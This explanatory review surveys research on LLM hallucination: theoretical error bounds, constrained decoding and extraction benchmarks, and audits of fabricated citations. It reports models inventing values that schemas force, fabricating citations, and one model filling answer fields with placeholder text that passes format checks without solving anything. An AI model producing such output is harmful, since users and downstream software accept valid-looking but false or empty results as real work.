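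The capitals example shows how the bound behaves. Three cities and three countries make nine statements, three valid and six errors. Suppose the training distribution contains the three valid ones equally often, but the model has learned nothing and gives all nine a probability of 1/9. That is below the threshold of 1/6, so δ is 0 and the classifier rejects every statement. It is wrong about the valid statements and right about the errors, so err_iiv is 1/2. The bound is then 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and the model's error rate is 2/3. If the model has instead learned the capitals and gives each valid statement a probability of 1/3, err_iiv is 0 and the bound is below zero. So the theorem doesn't imply that a model must make mistakes about capitals.

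The result assumes that the training distribution contains no errors and that every statement is either valid or erroneous. Kalai and colleagues expect real training text, which contains falsehoods, to produce even more errors. The bound is also informative only if |V|/|E| and δ are small. In the version with prompts, |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. This ratio is small for birthdays, which have two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. δ tends to be small in base models because training optimizes the model's predictions, and if δ were large, rescaling the probabilities of the accepted statements would improve those predictions.

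The theorem also applies most clearly to birthdays because they follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound for such facts, based on the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. The number of facts that appear once therefore indicates how many never appeared, and a model has to guess those.

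Informally, if the share is 20%, a base model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. The exact bound subtracts δ and two further terms, one of which shrinks as the number of training examples grows. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million training examples and 19% with a billion. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum.

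*Innovation* (2026) separates two claims associated with the 2023 result. The first is that a calibrated model must hallucinate, and the second is that it does so at a particular rate, roughly the probability of facts missing from its training text. One version of the bound on this rate becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, and removing this dependence requires an extra assumption about how probabilities are distributed.

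### Abstention and retrieval

Suppose the training text always answers a birthday question with a date, but a model always replies "I don't know" and so never makes an error. The model gives all its probability to "I don't know", which makes it the only response above the threshold. The training distribution gives that response no probability, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. The theorem therefore allows for a model without errors, as long as the model departs from the distribution it learned from. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that has a database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

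Later training can make a model less calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But losing calibration doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed also gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could raise a model's score but not lower it.

Retrieval affects a different part of the inequality, err_iiv. If software finds a document with the right birthday and adds it to the prompt, telling the valid answer from the errors becomes easy, and err_iiv can fall close to zero. The theorem still applies, but the minimum error rate it sets is low. If the search finds nothing, the model must again guess or abstain. A model that follows an incorrect document will also be wrong.

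### Evidential closure

Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, proves without using probabilities of error that a model's most probable output can be false even if every sentence in its training text is true. An output has evidential closure if everything in it is synonymous with some claim for which the model has evidence. Standard training doesn't impose this condition.

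A model trained only on the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" might produce "Paris is the capital of Italy". The training sentence is true whether or not Paris is the capital of Italy, and the model, given the same training text and prompt, would produce the same output in either case. Nothing in the procedure therefore ensures that the output is true.

The proof is sound but rather weak, because it varies the world while holding the text fixed. In reality, the text depends on the world. If Paris were the capital of Italy, people would have written that it was. The same reasoning would correctly show that a historian who goes beyond the documents might be wrong, but not how often historians are wrong. Bouyamourn says explicitly that the result means models can always hallucinate, not that they always do.

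*Language Without Propositions* also holds that true training data wouldn't be enough, but goes further by blaming the lack of any internal representation of propositions, the things that can be true or false. This explanation is harder to accept without qualification. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's internal activations contain signals that predict whether its statements are accurate. Those signals may not represent propositions, but they could still help steer a model away from some falsehoods.

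Bouyamourn proposes a remedy called Learn-Babble-Prune. In its text version, a designer takes an encyclopedia as the evidence and adds paraphrases of its sentences. A language model then generates candidate answers, and the system prints a candidate only if it matches the evidence or a paraphrase of it. Otherwise it prints "I don't know." If the paraphrases are right, the encyclopedia supports every answer the system prints from the candidates, but those answers can still be false if the encyclopedia is wrong. Bouyamourn therefore calls such a system "faithful" and reserves "factual" for one whose evidence is also correct.

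Bouyamourn acknowledges that the system can produce only as much as someone has verified, that reasonable people disagree about what counts as evidence, and that discarding outputs is inefficient. A strict version of the procedure would also reject "Paris and Rome are the capitals of different countries," because the sentence follows from two of the correct records together but paraphrases neither. A more permissive version would need a way to check inferences as well as paraphrases.

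### Does compression lose the link to evidence?

Kelly's preprint *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing* (2026) proposes a general law that systems that learn by compressing text preserve what recurs, such as grammar, genre and the usual form of a citation. They lose what Kelly calls indexical structure, the recoverable relation between a statement and the particular evidence it came from. A model learns how people use strings like "Smith (2019)" and can put one in the right place, but the string no longer points to what Smith found. On this view, larger models produce more convincing pointers without restoring the link to the evidence.

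Kelly separates accuracy from grounding. An output is grounded only if the process that produced it used the evidence for it, as when a scholar reads a source, judges what it shows and then cites it. Kelly argues that retrieval doesn't refute the law, because it adds a different kind of component, which supplies any grounding.

The distinction is a good one. A model that gives the right capital from stored patterns hasn't consulted a source, and writing "according to" is no evidence that it has. The claim about compression is less convincing, and Kelly supports it with an argument about mechanism and no new experiment. Thousands of pages may report what a famous paper found, and a model could learn that association just as it learns that Paris is the capital of France. Kelly would answer that an association isn't a pointer, because the sentence wasn't produced by consulting the evidence.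 That answer protects the law, but largely by definition. If grounding requires consulting the evidence, then text generated without consulting it is ungrounded at any scale.

Kelly also claims that current evaluations mainly measure surface plausibility. This is overstated, since grading against an answer key catches a date that is plausible but wrong. Kelly's more useful proposal is to measure "grounding recoverability", how far an independent verifier can recover the link between an output and its evidence. Finding a source that backs a claim shows that the claim is supported, not that the model got it from that source, but support is what matters to most readers.

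Kelly accepts that models are often accurate, because the regularities they learn track patterns in the world. For example, people mostly write that Paris is the capital of France because it is. As long as text depends on facts in this way, a model that has learned the text well will get many of the facts right, and a well-formed record can be good evidence that its content is true. The swapped capitals show that correct structure doesn't guarantee true content, but the correlation between the two could still have any strength short of perfect. Measuring that correlation for a given model and task requires comparing records with correct values.

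## Structured data: valid format and correct values

Developers often have a model fill in records that another program will read, such as invoices or database entries. A single missing bracket can stop that program, so developers need a valid format before anything else. They can describe the schema in the prompt and hope the model follows it, or use constrained decoding, which prevents the model from producing text that breaks the schema.

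### How constrained decoding works

Software first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which tokens may come next at any point in the record. It then repeats three steps until the record is complete:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, as usual.
2. The software sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero.
3. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks the next token from them.

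Suppose a field called "are_same_nationality" must be true or false. The model gives "false" a probability of 50%, "true" 30%, and a quotation mark, which would begin a text value such as "no", 20%. The software that enforces the format excludes the quotation mark, so "false" rises to 62.5% and "true" to 37.5%. The value will now have the right type, but "false" is still more likely than "true" by the same ratio, so if the correct value is "true", the model will probably still get it wrong.

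A field that accepts any text restricts the value even less, since "Italian" and "American" are both valid strings. So if the model finishes the record before reaching its token limit, constrained decoding guarantees the record's form and the type of each value, but not that the values are correct.

Tighter rules can catch some wrong values. *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026) describes a model that turned layer widths of 3.8 and 13.0 into 0.38 and 1.3, probably because it confused nanometres with ångströms. The extraction software checks each number against a range in the schema and returns any field outside the range to the model with an explanation. Range checks will normally miss small errors, such as 3.9 instead of 3.8, because both values fall within the range.

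A schema can also exclude the right answer. If a required field has no "not stated" option, a model that finds nothing in the document has to invent a value. *PhantomFill* (2026) tested this by giving models inputs that contained no answer and asking for prose, a record with a "no evidence" value, or a record with required fields and no such value. In the last condition, one model invented a sentiment in all 40 trials. Nine open models invented values in 60% to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet did so in 90%. An instruction meant to prevent this had no effect on four of the six models tested with it. Adding a "not stated" option at least allows the model to answer correctly.

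### Whether format requirements make answers worse

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that format restrictions, particularly constrained decoding, can hinder reasoning, though they can also improve accuracy on classification tasks. Many researchers then tried to fix the decoding step. It was a plausible cause because the software checks only whether the next token is allowed, which may lead the model to begin its output in a way it wouldn't otherwise have chosen and can't continue well.

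Later work suggests that most of the loss comes from the request for a format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free-form answers with answers to a prompt that asked for a format, with and without constrained decoding. It tested ten models on maths, science, logic puzzles and writing. Among six open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), the request alone lowered scores on the reasoning tasks by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models, all recent, lost almost nothing from the request.

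One of those three, gpt-5.4-nano, did badly when constrained decoding enforced a format other than JSON. Its maths accuracy fell by 59 points with XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. These are valid values for a text field, but they don't answer the question.

Lee and colleagues found that 71% of the structured answers were shorter than the free-form answers to the same questions, and that correct answers most often became wrong where the length changed most. This suggests that asking for a format interferes with how the model works out its answer. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two.

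Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions constrained decoding can't make the right answer less likely. The prompt, the preceding reasoning and the expected format must stay the same, and the schema must permit the right answer. If Y* is the right answer and has T tokens, then

> probability of Y* with constraints = probability of Y* without constraints ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

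where Z_t is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. No Z can exceed 1, so the division can't lower the result. In the true-or-false example Z is 0.8, which is why "true" rose from 30% to 37.5%. But the wrong answer "false" rose as well. The theorem shows that right answers don't become rarer, and leaves open whether valid wrong answers become more common.

In experiments with eleven open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format were the same. This doesn't necessarily contradict the further loss of 1.6 points that Lee and colleagues measured, because the two groups scored malformed outputs differently. Nguyen and colleagues counted a right answer as wrong if software couldn't extract it, so constrained decoding got credit for making answers readable. Lee and colleagues tried to recover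 answers from malformed outputs because they wanted to measure reasoning separately from format. The first kind of score is probably more relevant to a developer whose program rejects malformed records.

Nguyen and colleagues got their largest gains, up to 17.4%, by putting knowledge about the answer into the schema. For a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names, for example, the schema allowed only four-letter answers.

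I think the 2024 warning still applies to asking a weaker model to reason inside a record, but constrained decoding itself looks like a minor cause of the problem.

### The Structured Output Benchmark

These experiments mostly test whether a model can solve a problem. In data extraction, the answer is already in the source, and the model has to put the right values in the right fields. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, April 2026) tested 21 models on this. Each model received a source, a question and a schema, and had to return a matching record. Human reviewers produced the correct records, with a language model helping to draft and check them.

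The benchmark has 5,000 records based on Wikipedia paragraphs, 209 based on images of PDF pages, and 115 based on audio recordings of meetings. Every model received all three kinds of source as text. The PDF pages had gone through text recognition and human checks, and the meetings came with human transcripts. The scores therefore measure extraction from text, not from images or audio.

The main measure is value accuracy:

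> value accuracy = expected fields with exactly the right value ÷ all expected fields

A record that violates the schema scores zero. The best model was different for each kind of source:

| Source | Best model | Schema pass rate | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Images | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Audio | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

GPT-5.4 ranked first overall on an average of seven measures. Its schema pass rate was 99.3%, but its value accuracy was 79.8%, and only 46.9% of its text and image records were fully correct. These figures are averages that give more weight to complex schemas, and text accounts for about 93% of the total weight in the pass rate and value accuracy. On audio alone, its pass rate was 86.9% and its value accuracy was 18.0%.

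Value accuracy counts both real errors and harmless mismatches as wrong. In one meeting, the speakers gave the target market for a product as "15 to 35 years", but a model returned "25 to 35", which is a real error. An ISBN without the prefix "ISBN:" is a harmless mismatch.

### Two directors and five values

In one of the text records, the question is whether Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito have the same nationality. The source describes Ashby as an American film director and Ippolito as an Italian one. The schema has a list of directors, each with a name and a nationality, a true-or-false field for whether the nationalities match, and a free-text field for the reasoning. Five values remain if we exclude the reasoning, which a model could write correctly in many ways.

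Here is how the formula scores four possible outputs, all of which pass the schema:

| Output | First director | Second director | Same nationality? | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Hal Ashby, American | Ciro Ippolito, Italian | false | 5/5 |
| Nationalities swapped | Hal Ashby, Italian | Ciro Ippolito, American | false | 3/5 |
| Different wording | Hal Ashby, United States | Ciro Ippolito, Italian | false | 4/5 |
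| Different order | Ciro Ippolito, Italian | Hal Ashby, American | false | 1/5 |

The schema check does not detect the swap. Value accuracy does, but it still gives the record 3/5, and two of those three points are for names the model could have copied from the question. "United States" loses a point although it is essentially correct. The reordered record contains only true statements but scores lowest, below the swapped record with its two false ones. This happens because the formula compares directors by position, so only the final "false" matches.

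Singh and colleagues deliberately count position because the order of receipt items or speaker turns is part of the information. That makes sense for a receipt, but the order of these two directors doesn't matter. The researchers acknowledge that the rule can penalize correct lists, and propose that future schemas mark which lists have a meaningful order.

Omissions and additions cause further problems. A model that returned only Ashby would satisfy the schema and get three of the five values right. It would still score zero on the benchmark, because a text record's fields must overlap with the expected ones by at least 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, and here the overlap is 0.75. But if a record has twenty correct values and one invented extra, the overlap is about 0.98, so the record passes. The invented value does not lower the score, which is calculated only from expected fields, but it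 would stop the record from counting as fully correct.

A softer measure in the same benchmark gives partial credit for shared words, but it can score a wrong answer above a correct one. The wrong age range "25 to 35" shares two words with "15 to 35 years" and scores about 0.57. "First of December" for "December 1st" is correct but scores only 0.4, and "United States" for "American" scores zero. Automatic scores like these are best treated as flags for possible errors. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) also found mismatches in records that had passed their schemas, and it requires blinded human review before a flag counts as a confirmed error.

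The study has other limits. It checks values against the supplied text, so it tests whether the text supports them, not whether they are true. Singh and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, arguing that the answer is already in the text, so the scores may understate what the models can do with reasoning on. Their company's own model, Interfaze-Beta, is also in the ranking and came sixth overall, which is a reason to want an independent replication. They have released the data and code needed for one.

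The audio result needs the most caution. With only 115 records, a gap of a point or two between models means little. The transcripts are also cleaner than speech recognition would produce, so results from real recordings would probably be worse. But some questions ask for things like key decisions and action items, which a model can word and order in many correct ways, so the scoring may mark some correct answers wrong. The 23.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the best model misreports a meeting.

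### Two other ways to score a record

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) uses a schema that specifies the scoring rule for each field. An identifier must match exactly, an amount may differ by a small margin, and a language model judges whether two names mean the same thing. A language model also pairs up the items in a list before they are scored, so their order doesn't matter. These rules would probably remove both false alarms in the directors example, but they rely on a judge that can make mistakes.

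One study asked six models to extract records from 35 PDFs, using schemas of 12 to 369 fields, and compared the outputs with handmade records. Only 51% of the outputs were valid, and only 4.6% of fields passed. The 4.6% figure is a poor measure of how often values were wrong, because every field in an invalid output counts as a failure. No model produced a valid record for any of the seven company financial reports, whose 369-field schema accounts for 84% of all field scores. Without those reports, the pass rate is 28.0%. Among valid outputs it is 72.9%, though these tend to come from the easier documents.

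The 28.0% figure still combines different problems. Both Claude models scored zero on credit agreements because their provider limits PDFs to 100 pages. For sports results, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% of fields passed. A whole list of athletes counted as one field, which could fail even when most of its values were right.

Another benchmark named *ExtractBench* (2026) takes its expected values for real documents from agreement among several extraction systems, so readers should check which benchmark a score comes from.

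In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) first had GPT-4o generate records and then write an email from each one, and they checked the results by hand. This gave them 995 emails, such as requests for sick leave or IT support, with known values. They tested 22 open models, with GPT-4o as a reference.

GPT-4o and Gemma3 27B tied for first. Both scored 0.96 on a measure that combines missing and wrong fields and gives partial credit, but only 0.52 on a measure based on the share of fully correct records. So errors seem rare when counted by field, but about half the records contain at least one. Some of these errors may be differences in wording, since support tickets include a free-text description of the problem.

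The partial credit for text depends on how many letters a checker would have to change. If the right value is "American", "Armenian" would earn more credit than "United States".

### Enforcing the schema during extraction

All three benchmarks also compared extraction with and without an enforced schema. Tenckhoff and colleagues started with a prompt that contained the schema and an example. When they also enforced the schema, failed outputs across all models fell from 1,597 to 18. But mistakes, mostly wrong values, rose from 14,171 to 20,652, and fully correct records fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646.

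Some of that rise comes from how mistakes are counted, because the values in a failed output can't be marked wrong until enforcement makes it readable. But enforcement also seems to have made some correct records wrong. With enforcement, the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 produced 364 perfect records, down from 433.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) measures the share of all outputs that pass the schema but give a wrong answer, which it calls the "wrong-valid-schema rate". According to *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, that paper shows strict schemas can raise this rate even as validity approaches 100%. The rate can rise even when accuracy improves. Suppose that out of 100 outputs, 70 are right, 10 are valid but wrong, and 20 are invalid. If enforcing the schema makes all 100 valid and 75 of them are right, accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but the wrong-valid rate also rises, from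 10% to 25%. That increase still matters to users, because software automatically rejects invalid records but accepts valid ones with wrong values.

Singh and colleagues found that enforcement had little effect on value accuracy. In tests of three models on the audio records, the change ranged from −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

In the tests by Ferguson and colleagues, the providers' own enforcement modes reduced the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%, even though they are designed to guarantee validity. This happened mainly because providers support only some kinds of schema. All of them rejected the schema for résumés, which had produced 26 valid outputs without enforcement, so its rejection accounts for most of the net loss of 30. Enforcement made values more accurate in some tests and less accurate in others. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements dropped from 86.9% to 70.0%, while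 GPT-5.2's on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%. Because the effects vary this much, developers have to test enforcement on a sample of their own documents, for which they know the correct values, to find out whether it helps.

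## Citations and identifiers: whether the thing named exists

A citation claims that a particular work exists, and anyone can check that claim by searching public indexes. This makes citations the clearest test of reference. Scoring extracted records requires someone to prepare the correct values for each document, but for citations, publishers and librarians have already done most of that work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, rank citation checking among the easiest kinds of hallucination detection. They expect similar errors to be more common in policy reports and legal filings, which have no comparable index.

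### How a lookup works

Invented citations can look convincing. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, examine one that an AI model generated in an experiment. Its title is "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", and the listed authors are Schleider, Abel and Weisz. Schleider has published on this subject, and the other two have published with Schleider. The volume number fits the year, and the DOI begins like others from the same journal. But the DOI doesn't resolve, and the article doesn't exist.

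A lookup can catch this. In Topaz and colleagues' study of 26 models, a program searched the four indexes for the generated title, ignoring case and punctuation. After a person reviewed the candidate matches, the program followed the identifier and compared the journal, year and authors with the paper's record.

The title of the invented selenium paper scores about 0.85 for similarity to the real arsenic title it imitates. The threshold is 0.90, so the program wouldn't accept the arsenic paper as a match. Searching several indexes makes it less likely that a real paper will be treated as invented. OpenAlex turned up 548 real works from outside biomedicine, many of which a search of PubMed alone would probably have missed.

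The lookup sorts responses into four categories. A response is "verifiable" if its title matches a real paper and at least one identifier leads to that paper. It is a "partial match" if the title is real but no identifier leads to it, as when the arsenic citation carries the DOI of the 2012 rebuttal. It is "fabricated" if no index contains the title, and "declined" if the model refuses to give a citation. A verifiable citation may still have errors in its other fields.

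### What 26 models produced

Topaz and colleagues removed 69 citations from biomedical passages and asked language models to fill the gaps. Of the removed citations, 50 were fabrications from published papers and 19 were real. Of the models' 24,518 usable responses, 55.4% were fabricated citations, 30.9% were verifiable, 12.0% were partial matches and 1.7% were refusals to give a citation. Only 14.9% of responses were correct in every field.

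These averages include old and very small models. Ministral 3B, the worst of them, fabricated 98.4% of its citations and never produced a verifiable one. For the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of citations were fabricated and 31.8% were fully correct. Those results are much better than the averages, although some of the improvement may come from more recent training text.

The models rarely repeated the fabricated citations that the passages originally contained. The average similarity between the old and new titles was 0.34, and the identifiers almost never matched. So the models seem to have invented new citations instead of recalling fabricated ones from the literature.

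The study's rates apply to models without web search. The prompt also required a complete citation with an identifier, which may lead a model to supply details it would otherwise leave out. The fabricated share may include a few real but unindexed works. When the researchers accepted only PubMed numbers as identifiers, the verifiable share fell from 30.9% to 18.0%, but the fabricated share stayed at 55.4% because it is based only on titles.

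Fabrication rates vary with the task. In an early experiment described in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Walters and Wilder had two models write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked the 636 citations by hand. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%. GPT-4's rate is lower than the 35.3% for the 2026 models, but this doesn't mean models have become worse, because the tasks differ. A model writing a review can choose works it knows, while a model filling a gap needs a work for one particular claim.

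Fabrication rates also vary by topic. In an experiment described in the same paper, Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its citations on major depressive disorder but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models have to guess facts that seldom appear in their training text.

### Finding a work and describing it

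A model may cite a real paper but get its details wrong. Among the verifiable citations in the 26-model study, the journal was correct in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had typically named the first author correctly and invented the rest. Someone who checked only the title and first author would miss the error.

Models that are equally good at finding papers can differ greatly in how well they describe them:

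| Model | Verifiable, share of all responses | Authors correct, share of verifiable citations | Every field correct, share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |

A single invented coauthor makes the whole author list wrong, but shortening the list with "et al." is not penalized. The first column of figures, where the three models are nearly equal, is relevant to someone who only wants to find the paper. For an author who plans to print the citation, the relevant figures are in the last column, where even the best model was wrong almost half the time.

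Earlier models had the same weakness. *AI-assisted peer review* reports that in Walters and Wilder's experiment, 43% of GPT-3.5's citations to real works had substantive errors, as did 24% of GPT-4's.

### How declining changes the rate

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, 10.2%, but it also declined 52.1% of the time, saying that it couldn't supply reliable bibliographic information. It therefore answered only 47.9% of the time, and the rate among its answers was

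> 10.2 ÷ 47.9 = 21.3%

Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated 13.0% of its responses and declined to answer in fewer than 3%, so it fabricated at most about 13.4% of the answers it gave. Opus 4.8 has a lower fabrication rate than Sonnet 4.5 across all responses, but a higher one when declined responses are excluded.

Opus 4.8 gave a fabricated citation in 10.2% of requests and no citation in about half of them. Among the citations it gave, 21.3% were fabricated, which is the relevant rate for someone who already has a citation from it.

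A model could lower the first rate by declining at random, without becoming more reliable. Random refusals would leave the second rate unchanged on average, but that rate doesn't show how well a model chooses when to decline, because that depends on the answers it would have given instead. Declining may also have been the best response to some of these passages, since 50 of them originally relied on a paper that didn't exist, and perhaps no real paper could have replaced it.

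### Systems that can search

Web search gives a model access to correct records, but the model may not copy them correctly. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search. They gave the models the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for entries in BibTeX, a standard bibliography format. The scoring covered nine fields and allowed for different versions of a paper, such as a preprint and a journal article. Across the three models, 83.6% of the fields were correct, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct.

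Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for highly cited older ones. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely on memorized information even when they can search. But slow indexing of new papers probably explains part of the drop. On AI papers, all three models were less accurate for those published in 2026 than in 2025, including GPT-5, whose stated knowledge cutoff is October 2024. Presumably neither group was in its training data, so the difference must come mainly from what a search could find.

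In a second stage, the researchers gave the models records that a program called clibib had retrieved by identifier, and asked the models to revise their entries. The share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%, and the revision introduced errors into very few correct fields. But clibib had also supplied many of the records in the answer key, so the gain could be smaller against an independent key.

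Many search systems cite web pages by their addresses instead. A dead link may be invented, or its page may have disappeared. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to tell these cases apart. They classed a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy of the page, and otherwise as hallucinated.

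Across ten systems, mostly from 2025, between 5% and 18% of links were dead, and between 3% and 13% counted as hallucinated by this test. Two of the systems were "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent had 18.5% dead links, most with no archived copy. OpenAI's agent had 10.1%, but about two thirds of those led to pages that had once existed. An outdated search index would explain OpenAI's dead links better than invention would.

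The archive never saved some real pages, and the test counts those as invented when they disappear. This error inflates the hallucination rates, although the researchers describe them as lower bounds. It could also partly explain why none of the dead links from four OpenAI search models had an archived copy. Each of those models supplied only about 300 to 400 links.

Rao and colleagues then let three newer models test their own links and replace bad ones. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program still couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the final links, often because a site blocked it or required payment. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% led to a page that was live or merely blocked. The remedy worked less well for gpt-5-nano, a much smaller model, which kept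 proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

### Fabricated citations in published papers

One would expect far fewer fabrications in published papers than in model output, because authors, reviewers and editors can catch them before publication. The number that get through is hard to estimate because the two largest audits measure different things.

Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, checked citations in 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. For each of the 97.1 million citations with a PubMed number, a program retrieved the paper with that number and compared it with the citation. When they disagreed, the program filtered out formatting problems, partly with the help of a language model, and searched four indexes for the cited title. It did not find the titles of 4,046 citations,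 which appeared in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one such citation. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and for papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

From a sample of 500 entries, three reviewers estimated that 91% of the program's flags were correct. The researchers didn't measure how many fabrications the program missed. It never examined the 23% of citations without a PubMed number. An invented paper has no PubMed number, so a citation to one could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's number. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

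Zhao and colleagues checked whether the works cited in 2.5 million papers, 111 million citations in all, could be found. They looked up every title, removed non-academic sources, corrected badly extracted titles and searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some real works always remain unmatched, so they took the unmatched share before ChatGPT's release as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of citations in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a repository used mainly by social scientists and lawyers. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 excess unmatched citations in 2025.

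Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 8,140 hallucinated citations in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, about twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in over three years. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum, because the audit's method could detect only one kind of fabrication. The larger estimate doesn't identify which citations are fabricated, and anything else that has made titles harder to match since 2022 would inflate it. Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, since they tolerated spelling and formatting errors and ignored every field except the title.

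Fabrications can also damage the indexes that checkers rely on. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if Google Scholar had consistent evidence that several papers cited it. But they found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for nonexistent publications, created only because other papers cite them. A lookup with this rule may therefore accept an invented citation that several papers repeat.

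In smaller audits, people confirm individual cases, which gives firmer results for fewer papers. Naddaf and Quill describe an analysis by *Nature* and the company Grounded AI, whose software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their citations looked. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by trying the links, searching the web and looking through the cited journals' archives. They confirmed at least one invalid citation in 65 publications, cleared 22 and couldn't decide about 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages other than English.

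Audits of computer-science conferences have also combined automatic flags with human review. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated citations that the company GPTZero found in 53 of the 4,841 papers it scanned from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with such citations at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent event. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that final checks at ACL 2026 found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers.

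None of this proves that a language model produced any particular citation. Paper mills, companies that sell fraudulent papers, may be responsible for some. The timing does point to models, and Zhao and colleagues found higher rates in papers and fields with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing. In one case, Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist, learned that a paper in a dental journal had cited his work under a title he didn't recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the citation gave the journal as *Nature*. A co-author of the dental paper told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had suggested the citation and that it had slipped in during drafting. The dental journal corrected it.

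Such corrections are rare. When the *Lancet* team finished its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. Ordinary mistakes are far more common than invented references. About one in four citations in medical journals contains an error, according to the letter's estimate from earlier reviews, quoted in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

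### Whether the work supports the claim

A successful lookup shows that a work exists and that the citation describes it correctly, but not that the work supports the sentence citing it. Topaz and colleagues didn't test for this support, so a model could have received a perfect score by citing a well-known paper unrelated to the passage. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, told Retraction Watch that real but inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are a bigger problem than invented ones, and much harder to detect.

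In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with links. Software then opened each link, and another language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the statement it was cited for. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the statements, depending on the model.

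Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered the supported share from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of links worked at every setting, so checking only whether links worked would not have revealed the decline.

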